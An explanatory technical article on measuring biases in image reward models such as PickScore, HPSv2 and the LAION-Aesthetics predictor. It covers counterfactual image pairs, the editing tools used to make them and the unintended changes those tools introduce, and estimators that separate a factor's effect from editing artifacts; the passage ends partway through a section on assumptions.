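# Measuring biases of image reward models with controlled changes to images and prompts

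## What image reward models score and what a controlled test isolates

An image reward model is a learned function that takes an image, usually together with a text prompt, and returns one number for how good the image is. In symbols it is r(x, y), with x the prompt and y the image. Developers of image generators use these functions (scorers, for short) in place of human raters, who are slow and cost money. Most scorers learn from human choices. People see two images made for the same prompt and pick one, and training adjusts r until the picked image tends to get the higher score. The usual rule for this, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

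P(people pick y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 1 means about 73%.

The votes record which image won, but not why. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that the two images in an ordinary pair often differ in style, artifacts and fidelity to the prompt all at once, so a scorer can predict votes well by tracking surface appearance. A scorer can therefore be accurate on votes and still give extra credit for, say, saturated colours or light skin. Testing whether a particular scorer does so requires changing only the colour or the skin tone.

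### How the main kinds compute a score

The simplest kind rests on CLIP, an OpenAI network with one encoder for text and one for images. Each encoder outputs a vector, called an embedding, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well text and image match. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, fine-tuned CLIP on more than half a million choices by users of a web app and called the result PickScore. HPSv2, from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, is CLIP fine-tuned on 645,090 choices by hired annotators. Both have the form

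r(x, y) = T · (t · v)

where t is the text vector, v the image vector and T a scaling constant. HPSv2 reports scores with T = 100, which puts the average image from the early Stable Diffusion generators near 27. Prompt and image meet only in that last product; the image encoder computes v without any access to the prompt.

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a scorer on about 137,000 comparisons. The scorer starts from BLIP, another image-text network, and combines text and image features earlier, through cross-attention. A small network then computes the score from the combined features.

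The LAION-Aesthetics predictor takes no prompt. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a linear model on top of CLIP image embeddings that predicts how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The reward r(x, y) therefore reduces to r(y), and only changes to the image can change the score.

A fourth approach, VQAScore, needs no preference votes. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, insert the prompt into a question ("Does this figure show …?"), give the question and image to a vision-language model, and use the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. They argue that CLIP's text encoder tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words, so it encodes "a horse eating grass" and "grass eating a horse" similarly. *DEPICT* (2026), a newer measure of how well images match prompts, still includes the original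 question and uses the same probability.

Vision-language models can also learn from votes. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) added a small scoring network to Qwen2-VL and trained it on 1.17 million comparisons. Its last layers output a mean and a spread, not a single value, to allow for pairs on which annotators disagree. By late 2026, larger versions of this design are in use alongside older scorers. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B. They used about 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare images blind. They also used PickScore, by then three years old, as a training reward. Alongside these scorers, they ran a vision-language judge that answers a list of yes/no questions written for each prompt and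 returns the fraction answered "yes".

### What the scores decide

Scores are first used to filter a generator's training data. Schuhmann's predictor cut the LAION-5B collection of web images down to 1.2 billion English-captioned images with a score of 4.5 or more, 600 million at 5 or more, and 625,000 at 6.5 or more. Stable Diffusion V1 was trained on the 5+ subset. NVIDIA's data-curation toolkit includes the same predictor as a classifier, *image.classifiers.aesthetic*. Scores can also be used to choose among a trained generator's outputs. Best-of-n selection produces n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest r(x, y). Xu and colleagues picked one image out of 64 this way, and in tests by Kirstain and colleagues, human raters preferred PickScore's selection to the generator's plain output 71.4% of the time. Researchers also compare generators by their average scores over a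 fixed set of prompts. Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights to raise the expected r(x, y), minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) raises the score without changing the weights, by adjusting the random noise from which the image starts.

A small preference in the scorer can have large consequences in these uses. Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the candidates, so a slight advantage decides the outcome whenever two images have close scores. The 6.5 threshold keeps about one in 1,900 of the images that pass 4.5, and a modest shift in score can move an image above it. Fine-tuning amplifies a preference the most. When Ban and colleagues optimised the generator FLUX.2-dev against PickScore or their own scorer alone, the score kept climbing while image quality levelled off and then fell. Filtering can also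 pass a preference on to the next scorer. Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to choose the top 10% of photographs in each category for HPSv3's training data.

### Why comparing two groups of existing images misleads

Portraits of women and portraits of men can receive different average scores even when gender has no effect on the scores. Suppose a scorer gives studio-lit portraits 6.0 and all others 5.0, and 80 of 100 portraits of women are studio-lit, against 30 of 100 portraits of men. The portraits of women then average 5.8 and those of men 5.3, solely because of the lighting.

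| | Studio-lit | Other lighting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 portraits at 6.0 | 20 portraits at 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Men | 30 portraits at 6.0 | 70 portraits at 5.0 | 5.3 |

Portraits of women score 0.5 higher on average than portraits of men, entirely because of lighting. The share of portraits that are studio-lit is 50 percentage points higher for women, and studio light adds 1.0 to a portrait's score.

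The same imbalance can hide a real preference. If the scorer now adds 0.5 to every portrait of a man, men get 6.5 in studio light and 5.5 otherwise. The men's average rises to 0.3 × 6.5 + 0.7 × 5.5 = 5.8, the same as the women's, so comparing the averages doesn't reveal the scorer's preference for men.

Comparing within each column of the table would fix both cases, because lighting is the only thing that differs and it is recorded. Real portraits also differ in background, pose, crop, age and retouching, and in properties nobody recorded, so sorting by the recorded properties would still leave the unrecorded differences.

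In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind by looking at which words occur more often than chance in the captions of images that the LAION-Aesthetics predictor scored 6.5 or higher. Among the identity terms they tried, "woman" and "women" were the most over-represented, with 15,706 captions, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. This disparity matters to anyone who trains on the filtered data, whatever its cause, because it affects who appears in the data. But it does not show that the predictor responds to gender. The predictor never receives the caption, and the high-scoring images came disproportionately from sites where independent photographers and artists show their work. If women appear more often in that sort of photograph, lighting and polish could produce much of the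 gap. The researchers note that an audit can demonstrate a disparity without conclusively explaining it, and they looked for its origins in public records of how the predictor was developed.

### The counterfactual pair

A counterfactual pair consists of two inputs that differ in one factor only. For a factor in the image, one starts from a base image y, makes an altered version y′, keeps the prompt x, and computes

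d = r(x, y′) − r(x, y)

Both images have the same lighting, background, pose and crop, as well as any details nobody recorded, so none of these can account for d. In the example above, each portrait would be paired with a version that has the other gender presentation and the same lighting. In every pair, the first scorer would then score both versions the same and the second would score the man's version 0.5 higher, regardless of how many women in the sample were studio-lit.

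The effect of the factor is the average of d over many base images, which statisticians call an average treatment effect. In the toy example, every pair gives the same d. A real scorer may raise its score for extra saturation in a landscape and lower it in a portrait, in which case the average depends on how many of each the sample contains. A measured effect is therefore specific to the scorer, the base images and the prompts. For CLIP-type scorers, d = T · t · (v′ − v). The edit changes the image vector by the same amount whatever the prompt, and the text vector t determines how much that change affects the score.

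Scorers suit such a test better than people do in one respect, because a scorer can process both versions of an image. A doctor who gives a patient a drug never sees how that patient would have done without it. A scorer with fixed weights that outputs a number directly will also return the same number for the same input. Judges that compare two images side by side need some extra care because the order of the images can affect the verdict, so Ban and colleagues had theirs judge each pair in both orders.

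The hard part is making y′. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran five widely used scorers on sets of matched images that vary race and gender. They call these sets "counterfactual" but concede that the images are not strict counterfactuals, because earrings, facial hair or small background details often change too. They add that a true counterfactual for race is not well defined.

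A controlled test can also change the prompt and hold the image fixed. Su and colleagues gave scorers one image with a correct and an incorrect caption and counted how often the correct one scored higher. On captions about where objects are, PickScore got 50.6% right and HPSv2 50.0%, where guessing gives 50%. On ordinary preference pairs from the ImageReward test set, the same two scorers reach 61.6% and 65.7%. Their ability to predict human preferences evidently depends little on reading spatial relations, which tests on ordinary pairs would not have shown as clearly. HPSv3 did much better on the position captions, at 85.9%, but below the 97.0% of a vision-language model without preference training.

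### Sensitivity and bias

A nonzero effect means that the scorer is sensitive to the factor, which may well be appropriate. For example, if the prompt asks for a cartoon of a fox and the altered version looks like a photograph, the score should drop. A score change is a bias only if the prompt leaves the factor open or if people would not endorse the score change.

Ban and colleagues encountered this distinction when optimising against a preference scorer pushed their generator towards photorealism, even for prompts that explicitly asked for a cartoon. They treated this as a fault for those prompts but left it alone where the user had asked for a photograph. Su and colleagues show a similar case, in which a generator tuned on HPSv3 was asked for a flat vector logo on a white background and produced a photorealistic portrait on black. Both results come from training, not controlled tests.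 The logo and the portrait differ in far more than style, so that example suggests a preference for photorealism but doesn't measure it.

One can usually tell whether a prompt leaves a factor open by reading it. Ban and colleagues had a language model label prompts as strict, neutral or open, according to how much freedom they give the generator. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with it on 77.8%, or 89.5% when counting only whether a prompt was strict. Demographic factors are often clearer. "A photo of a doctor" specifies neither race nor gender, and Abdel Magid and colleagues take demographic neutrality as the standard for such prompts.

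Whether a score difference is a bias depends on whether people would endorse it, not only on whether the prompt leaves the changed factor open. "A photo of a doctor" specifies neither the doctor's gender nor the image's focus. People may object if the score depends on gender, but hardly anyone would object if a blurred version scored lower. People can also object to a score difference when the prompt names the factor. An image of the wrong gender should lose points under both "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", but people might well object if the loss were three times as large under one prompt as under the other.

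A test that involves only the scorer cannot check this second condition. Suppose extra saturation raises the score by 0.3 on average. That result would be the same whether people liked the saturated versions as much as the score implies, only a little, or not at all, so finding out requires asking people to compare the same pairs. Developers decide implicitly whether such properties should matter. Ban and colleagues, for example, randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation during training to make their scorer less dependent on such properties. This is sensible for most prompts, but less obviously so for one that asks for a faded photograph.

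The votes used to train a scorer are a poor substitute for asking people directly, because they come from particular groups. HPSv2's annotation team had 57 members, and Wu and colleagues warn that the data may carry the annotators' biases. Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings behind the LAION-Aesthetics predictor to members of an English-language photography contest site, 294 AI enthusiasts who rated generated images, and 18 more who rated logos. A scorer could reproduce such a group's taste perfectly and still respond to saturation or skin tone in ways that most other people would reject.

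Collecting new judgments is also difficult, partly because raters often disagree. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs. Wu and colleagues report 78% agreement on a test set with a wider range of generators, with lower agreement when the two generators were of similar quality. The two images in a counterfactual pair are nearly identical by design, so raters will probably disagree often and many will be needed. Raters also do not know what the person who wrote a prompt had in mind. In the study by Kirstain and colleagues, experts guessed the original user's choice with 68.0% accuracy, against 56.8% for random guessing. Finally, what people pick can differ from what they would endorse. For example, someone may choose the lighter-skinned of two portraits in a quick vote and still reject a scorer that takes points off for dark skin.

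## Tools for making matched images and what else they change

Every tool for making a counterfactual pair changes something besides the factor being tested. Arithmetic on pixel values changes the least, but it can't turn a man's face into a woman's. An instruction-based editor can do that from one sentence, though it redraws the whole picture. The tools below are listed roughly from most to least controlled.

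### Arithmetic on the pixels

The auditor supplies the base image y, a mask m that equals 1 where the image should change and 0 elsewhere, and a function f, for example one that adds 10 units of lightness. The altered image is

y′ = m · f(y) + (1 − m) · y

computed separately at each pixel. Outside the mask the two images are identical. Inside it the auditor knows the change exactly and can repeat it at any strength.

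Unintended changes come from the mask and from the edit function f. A skin mask from a segmentation network may include lips, eyebrows or a strip of wall. A hard mask edge leaves a visible outline, while softening it spreads the change beyond the skin. Pixel values have a maximum, usually 255, so lightening a face with bright highlights flattens them and removes some of the face's shading. Saving only the altered copy as a JPEG adds compression artifacts to one image of the pair. Subtracting one image from the other reveals most of these faults.

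However, it can't show what the changed pixels represent, because brighter skin pixels can come from lighter skin or stronger lighting. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered sorting people in generated images by skin tone and found that the skin tone estimates were highly sensitive to lighting and shading.

### Moving through a generator's latent space

A face generator G turns a list of numbers z, called the latent vector, into an image, and nearby vectors give similar faces. If an auditor can find a direction n along which apparent gender changes, then G(z) and G(z + αn) form a matched pair, where α sets the size of the step.

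Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, built a large set of faces this way. They sampled 100,000 images from EG3D, a generator that models the head in 3D, and labeled their race and gender with a public classifier. They then trained linear classifiers to predict those labels from the latent vector, one for gender and one each for White, Black and East Asian. Each edit direction is perpendicular to the corresponding classifier's flat boundary in the latent space. From 1,000 random starting faces (seeds), a human annotator kept 300 whose six race-gender versions all looked realistic and matched the intended groups. Clustering reduced these to 100 with varied face shapes.

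The researchers varied age and expression with further learned directions, lighting with a separate relighting network, and pose with EG3D's own controls. They painted everything outside the head white, partly because some backgrounds contained artifacts such as stray fingers. Nine people rated each image on age, expression, gender, skin type and how fake it looked.

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, named the dataset CausalFace and used a larger version with 30 variants of each race-gender face, 18,000 images in all. They report that the edits worked equally well across groups, based on human ratings. They also found small brightness differences between the race-gender versions and did not correct them.

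Their experiments suggest that such leaks can matter. They measured how strongly CLIP associates a face with words such as "friendly" while changing one attribute at a time. Smiling changed these associations more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so if a gender edit also adds a faint smile, the smile could noticeably shift their scores.

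#### Why an edit direction brings makeup with it

Suppose two latent numbers control face shape and makeup. Within each gender, they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Women average 2 units higher than men on shape and 1 unit higher on makeup. The best linear classifier for gender then gives shape twice as much weight as makeup. Makeup gets some weight because it helps predict the label, even though it isn't part of what the auditor means by gender. The edit direction is therefore (2, 1), and a step from the average man to the average woman adds 2 units of shape and 1 unit of makeup.

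The remedy is to label makeup as well, learn its direction, and subtract that part from the gender direction: (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0). This works only for attributes that somebody has labelled. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) describes a method for editing images by attribute. Before testing combined edits to smiles, glasses, hats and gender, it added labels for "male", "wearing lipstick", "bald" and "wearing hat" to the training so that these attributes would not change unless requested. In a stripped-down version with less protection against such changes, giving a woman a beard also gave her male facial features, and making someone bald changed their skin colour or age.

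The generator's training photographs can cause the same problem. If they include few men in lipstick, the generator may render such faces badly or produce a more common kind of face instead, whatever direction the auditor chose. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), whose approach CausalFace extends, reports that the generator StyleGAN2 produced mostly Caucasian-looking faces, which also made up most of its training photographs. Using labels from human observers to steer the sampling towards other faces only partly solved the problem.

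#### Diffusion autoencoders

Latent directions work best on generated faces. To edit a real photograph, the auditor must first find a z that reproduces it, and the match is often poor. A diffusion autoencoder stores the photograph in two parts. An encoder compresses the main content into a short semantic code. The diffusion process normally turns random noise into an image step by step, but here it runs backwards from the photograph to produce a noise map, which holds the remaining detail, such as loose hairs and skin texture. The auditor shifts the code along a learned direction, leaves the noise map unchanged, and decodes the two together.

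Reconstruction improves, but editing along the direction still changes correlated attributes. *Causal-Adapter* tested this on simple drawings of a pendulum, a light and the shadow they produce, where moving the light should not move the pendulum. After the light was moved, the average error in the pendulum's angle was 0.132 for CausalDiffAE, a method built on a diffusion autoencoder, and 0.035 for Causal-Adapter.

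### Generating the versions together

A text-to-image model often produces two quite different pictures from prompts that differ by one word, even when it starts from the same noise. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) note in *SocialCounterfactuals* that changing "Hispanic female" to "Asian male" in a prompt for a photo of a doctor can also change the background. To limit such changes, they used Prompt-to-Prompt, which carries the layout of one image over to the other.

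It acts on cross-attention, the part of the network through which the prompt influences the image. At each step of noise removal, the network computes a weight for every image location i and every word j:

A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

Here q_i is a vector computed from the image at location i, k_j is a vector computed from word j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax makes the weights at each location add up to 1. Location i then receives the weighted sum Σ_j A_ij · v_j, where the vector v_j holds the content of word j. The weights for one word across all locations form a map of where that word affects the image. For example, the map for "doctor" has high values over the figure and low values over the wall behind it.

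To make a pair, Prompt-to-Prompt does the following:

1. It generates an image for "a photo of a male doctor" and stores the attention maps from every step.
2. It starts "a photo of a female doctor" from the same noise.
3. For a share p of the steps, it replaces the second prompt's maps with the stored ones but keeps the second prompt's content vectors. "Female" now acts exactly where "male" acted.
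4. In the remaining steps the second prompt uses its own maps, so details such as hair can adapt.

The layout is preserved because a diffusion model forms large shapes early, while noise still hides finer detail. A high p keeps the pose and background but can prevent changes that need a new outline, such as longer hair. A low p allows the background to change. Some leakage remains at any p because the text encoder processes the words together. The content vector for "doctor" is slightly different after "female" than after "male", so the coat or stethoscope may also change.

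No single p suits every prompt, so Howard and colleagues drew p at random between 0.1 and 0.9 and generated 100 candidates for each set. They combined 260 occupations with pairs of attributes drawn from race, gender and physical characteristics, producing 54,080 captions and 5.4 million images. They then discarded images with low CLIP similarity to their caption or to the rest of the set, images that a filter flagged as unsafe for work, and sets in which CLIP did not detect the intended attributes. About 171,000 images remained. In samples of 100 race-gender sets, 90.8% of images fitted their captions before the last filter and 97.5% after it.

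These figures show that the intended attributes are usually present, but give little information about what else differs within a set. The filter for similarity between images requires only a CLIP cosine above 0.2, which even unrelated photographs usually exceed. Filtering with CLIP also favours images of people whose race and gender CLIP can easily classify, so audits of CLIP-based scorers may find larger effects on this dataset than they would on more ambiguous faces.

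#### Separate generation, and how PAIRS differs

The loosest method generates images independently for each prompt. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) used this method to look for biases in image generators, producing 48 images for each original prompt and each altered one. It compared whole sets of images because no image in one set was matched to an image in the other. An auditor can compare a scorer's average results on such sets, but the difference may come from lighting or background, as it may with two groups of existing photographs.

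The method used to make PAIRS, a smaller dataset, falls between this and shared attention. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) prompted the commercial generator Midjourney for scenes such as a photo portrait of a person cooking dinner. Once they had an acceptable image, they applied Midjourney's "variation" command with a prompt that named a different race and gender. They repeated this until they had a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in the same scene. PAIRS contains 200 images of 50 scenes. Of these scenes, 20 show ambiguous occupations, 20 show daily life and 10 could look either criminal or innocent, such as someone opening a window.

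The two researchers checked every set by hand and accepted small background differences that a person would consider irrelevant. They argue that if such differences increase a model's bias, that is itself a problem. This argument is reasonable for the chatbots they tested, which had to say whether someone was a doctor or a nurse, but weaker for scorers, which are supposed to respond to small visual differences. A tidier kitchen may deserve a higher score, and 50 scenes may be too few for such differences to average out.

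Abdel Magid and colleagues ran their audit on CausalFace, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS together, which offers some protection because the three datasets have different leaks.

### Repainting a photograph

In inpainting, the auditor supplies a photograph, a mask and a prompt, and a diffusion model fills the masked area to fit its surroundings. If the auditor then pastes the original pixels back outside the mask, that area stays exactly as it was. Otherwise it may change slightly, because most of these models compress the whole image before editing it and decompress it afterwards. Inside the mask, repainting a face to change its gender also changes the expression, apparent age and skin texture. A larger mask lets more details change, but a mask that is too tight can leave features that don't match the new face, such as the original hairline.

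Instruction-based editors need no mask, only a photograph and a sentence such as "make this person look twenty years older". *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Shuo Chen, Huang et al., 2026) explains that one such editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, compresses the photograph into a sequence of vectors and places them next to the noisy vectors of the image under construction. At each step the network can copy from the photograph but doesn't have to. It generates every pixel of the output anew, and details stay the same because training made copying likely. The paper's examples of failure include "add glasses", which also subtly alters hair and skin, and "remove the sign", which also shifts the lighting of the whole scene.

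A careful prompt can help limit unintended changes. Haodong Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, made the FOCUS dataset with Google's editor Nano Banana Pro. They requested ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people at work, one for each combination of five races and two genders. They instructed the editor to keep the background, camera angle, pose, clothing, expression, approximate age and lighting, and to change mainly facial skin and features. They allowed changes to hair and accessories where the new face would otherwise look incoherent.

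The team then measured the differences between images made from the same photograph, which averaged 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it. A scorer processes the whole frame, so changes outside the face can also affect its score. If those figures are averages per pixel and the face fills a tenth of the picture, the total change outside the face is about 40% larger than the change inside it. GPT-4o recognised the intended race in 97.9% of the images it checked and the intended gender in all of them. Expression was less stable. In 12.1% of versions it differed from the most common expression in the set, although the prompt included an instruction to preserve it.

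Editing only the face can also create a mismatch, such as a feminine face on a body that still looks like a man's. When vision-language models guessed people's salaries from these images, the gap between genders was 0.112 when the face matched the original body and 0.148 when it did not. The mismatch seems to have enlarged the gap.

### Four checks on an edited image

Researchers who build counterfactual image generators have standard checks for their output. *Causal-Adapter* uses all four below, partly following a 2024 benchmark by Melistas and colleagues. Let E(y, a) be the result of editing image y so that the factor has value a, and let a₀ be its original value.

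**Effectiveness** means that the edit changed the factor as intended. To test this, one runs a classifier on E(y, a) and checks that it returns a or, for a graded factor such as age, measures the error. The classifier should be independent of the editing tool, because a tool tuned against a classifier can make it return a with changes that people barely see.

**Composition** means that a null edit returns the same image, so E(y, a₀) should equal y. The usual measure is LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features, which is 0 for identical images. On CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits, null edits scored 0.276 for an older GAN-based method, 0.122 for a hierarchical autoencoder and 0.017 for Causal-Adapter. With the GAN, comparing a scorer's output on y and E(y, a) would mix the effect of the factor with the effect of passing through the tool. Comparing E(y, a)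 with E(y, a₀) removes much of that problem because both images have passed through the tool. FOCUS allows this kind of comparison because all ten versions of each photograph are edited.

**Reversibility** means that undoing an edit restores the original image, so E(E(y, a), a₀) should equal y. When glasses were added or removed and the edit was then undone, the average pixel error was 0.185 for the earlier method DiffCounter and 0.049 for Causal-Adapter. This check catches lost detail but misses unintended changes that the reverse edit also undoes. For example, an editor passes if it always adds lipstick when it makes a face female and always removes it when it reverses the edit.

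**Minimality** is how little an edit changes beyond the intended attribute. Auditors can run classifiers for other attributes, compare pixels outside the region that should change, or compute an overall distance. A single summary number can mislead. On the measure used in the Causal-Adapter paper, where lower is better, a simple autoencoder scored 0.299 on CelebA and the paper's own method scored 0.310. Yet the autoencoder changed the picture far more in null edits, which should change nothing (0.282 against 0.017 on LPIPS).

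Whether an edit is minimal also depends on what the auditor counts as part of the factor. Causal-Adapter can, by design, extend a change to related attributes, so making a man older may also make him bald. This suits an auditor who wants to measure how a reward model scores older men as they usually look, but the hair loss would confound a measurement of facial ageing alone.

### How much instruction-based editors change unasked

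*Causal-Adapter* compares its method with three instruction-based editors on a subset of CelebA. It uses classifiers to check whether each edit worked and LPIPS to measure how much the edited image differs from the original.

| Editor | Age edit worked | LPIPS | Gender edit worked | LPIPS | Beard edit worked | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-Adapter | 72% | 0.073 | 100% | 0.053 | 80% | 0.028 |
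| Qwen-Image-Edit | 62% | 0.150 | 90% | 0.158 | 92% | 0.133 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext-dev | 34% | 0.056 | 46% | 0.048 | 88% | 0.067 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 44% | 0.075 | 68% | 0.082 | 86% | 0.022 |

FLUX.1 Kontext-dev changed the picture least in the age and gender edits, apparently largely because it often failed to make the edit. An auditor who selected a tool by LPIPS alone would choose it and then measure an effect close to zero. Qwen-Image-Edit made more of the requested edits but altered roughly two to three times as much of the picture. It also sometimes changed gender when editing age. The gender classifier gave the expected answer for 84% of its age-edited faces, compared with 98% for the other two instruction-based editors.

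Beard edits did worst on this point, with the gender classifier right for only 36% to 50% of faces, whichever method made the edit. Either the editors made women's faces more masculine when they added the beard, or the classifier treats any beard as a sign of a man, and the test can't distinguish the two. The comparison is also small. All its percentages are even numbers, which suggests about 50 images, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. It also favours the paper's own method, Causal-Adapter, which was trained on labelled CelebA faces, while the other editors worked from text prompts.

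Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, gave six editing models sequences of four instructions about hair, glasses, hats or head position, and evaluated about a million images. After each edit, Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded eight properties of the face, and any unrequested change counted as an over-edit. The models averaged 25 over-edits per 100 instructions. On CelebA, the rate ranged from 14 for Nano Banana to 64 for FLUX.1-dev. Many over-edits followed familiar associations. For example, models asked for a bob cut often also made the hair straight or brown.

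The count of over-edits is rough because Gemini agreed with human annotators on only about 80% of the properties, so some over-edits will be labelling errors. The eight properties also cover only hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position, so the count excludes changes to skin, lighting or expression. A face-recognition model gives a rough measure of changes to the face itself. Similarity to other photographs of the same celebrity fell by roughly 22% to 33% for most editors, averaged over the four steps, though a requested hat or a turned head accounts for part of that drop. An auditor can at least avoid accumulated damage by making every version directly from the base image.

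Over-editing rates also differed between groups. In the dataset with skin-tone labels, dark-skinned men had the highest rate, and older faces usually had higher rates than younger ones. Men's rates may be higher partly because two of the eight properties counted are beard and moustache, but that would not explain a difference between dark-skinned and light-skinned men. Uneven over-editing harms an audit more than uniform over-editing because it doesn't cancel out when the auditor compares groups. If an editor damages portraits of dark-skinned men more often, a scorer that gives damaged images lower scores will appear biased against dark-skinned men.

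Image editors can also change skin tone when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used three open editors (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and a late-2025 version of Qwen-Image-Edit) to apply 20 prompts to 84 portraits balanced by race, gender and age. The prompts described people such as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and none mentioned skin, race or a change of gender. Two vision-language models compared each of the 5,040 outputs with its source portrait and rated 62% to 71% of them, depending on the editor, as having lighter skin. The share was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people.

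Human raters saw the same kind of racial disparity but a smaller shift. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change and higher means lighter, they gave the three editors averages of 3.18 to 3.22. The models had rated the same images 3.46 to 3.64, about three times as far from "no change", so the direction of the shift is more certain than its size. The prompts also called for large and socially loaded changes, and a request to change only a hat might lighten skin less. Still, anyone who uses such an editor to vary gender or occupation should measure skin lightness before and after, because a scorer's preference for light skin could otherwise be mistaken for a preference about gender or occupation.

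Seo and colleagues also tried adding a description of the person's visible features to the prompt. With FLUX.2-dev, this reduced unwanted changes of apparent race, most of all in source images of Black and Indian people. The reported size of the benefit is hard to accept, though, because the reductions average 0.87 points across the seven racial groups, while the editor's mean score without the description was only 0.62 points above the lowest possible value.

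Shuo Chen and colleagues tried to reduce unrequested changes by training the editor with rewards based on its output images. They argue that the older approach, which penalises an edit for changing many latent values, does little in modern editors because the decoder can spread even a small latent change over the whole picture. In their method, a vision-language model compares the source image, the instruction and several candidate edits, then lists what each candidate failed to change and what it changed without being asked. Training favours candidates with short lists. Training FLUX.1 Kontext this way raised its average score on an automatic measure of edit quality from 5.21 to 5.88 across four benchmarks, but pixel change outside the intended area fell by only 8.4% on 600 examples.

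## Estimating an effect when the matched images are imperfect

If an editor smooths the skin while adding glasses, the difference in score between the photograph and its edited copy combines the effects of the glasses and the smoothing. Separating these effects requires extra edited images or measurements, and each method relies on an assumption about how the unwanted changes behave.

### The effect to estimate

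Let the factor be 1 when an image has some attribute, such as glasses, and 0 when it doesn't. For every base image, imagine two ideal versions, y(1) with the attribute and y(0) without it, identical in all other ways. In these terms, the average treatment effect is

ATE = average of r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)) over all base images

The same average over only the images that already have the attribute is the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT. Over only the images that lack it, it is the average treatment effect on the untreated, or ATU. All three subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it, so a positive number always means that the attribute raises the score. If a share p of the images have the attribute,

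ATE = p · ATT + (1 − p) · ATU

ATT and ATU can differ a lot. Suppose glasses lower the score by 0.1 in office portraits and by 0.5 in beach portraits, and most people with glasses in the sample are in offices. The ATT is then close to −0.1, while the ATU may be closer to −0.5. An auditor needs the ATT to find out how much a data filter penalises existing portraits of people with glasses. The ATU is more relevant to whether fine-tuning would discourage a generator from adding glasses to faces without them.

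### Three estimators

For any photograph, at most one of the two ideal versions exists. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem for text reward models, which score an answer to a prompt. It used a language model to rewrite each answer to add or remove an attribute, such as positive sentiment, and found that the model also fixed typos and tidied the formatting. The paper's three estimators apply directly to images.

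The simplest estimator is the average score of images with the attribute minus the average score of images without it. It needs no editing, but it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two groups. The other two estimators use edited images. As before, E(y, a) is the result of editing image y so that the factor has the value a. The prompt stays fixed, so the formulas omit it.

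| Estimator | Base image lacks the attribute | Base image has the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single edit | r(E(y, 1)) − r(y) | r(y) − r(E(y, 0)) |
| Double edit | r(E(y, 1)) − r(E(E(y, 1), 0)) | r(E(E(y, 0), 1)) − r(E(y, 0)) |

The single edit compares an original image with an edited one. The double edit, called RATE, compares an edited image with one that the editor has changed and then changed back. Both of these images have been through the editor, so any change the editor always makes should appear in both. Averaging the left column estimates the ATU, averaging the right column estimates the ATT, and the weighted average of the two estimates the ATE.

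Suppose the attribute adds 0.2 to the score and any edit adds 0.3 by smoothing the picture. If an image without the attribute scores 5.0, its ideal counterpart with the attribute would score 5.2.

| | Starts without the attribute | Starts with the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Edited once | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Edited back, no further smoothing | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Single-edit estimate | 0.5 | −0.1 |
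| Double-edit estimate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Edited back, second pass adds a further 0.1 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Double-edit estimate in that case | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For images that start without the attribute, the single edit gives 0.5, although the true effect is 0.2. The double edit gives 0.2 if the second pass doesn't change the smoothing. If the second pass adds a further 0.1, the double edit gives 0.1. For images that start with the attribute, the same extra 0.1 raises the double edit's estimate to 0.3.

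The errors have opposite signs in the two columns, so they cancel in a sample where half the images have the attribute. They cancel even for the single edit, where the average of 0.5 and −0.1 is the true effect of 0.2. But this works only if the editor adds the same amount to both groups, which an auditor can't assume. Balancing the sample is easy and worth doing, but it doesn't replace a check on the editor.

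### What the double edit assumes

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the double edit estimates the effect correctly on average. They divide an image or text into the target attribute W, the properties Z that the editor never changes, and the properties ξ that it may change, such as typos or smoothness.

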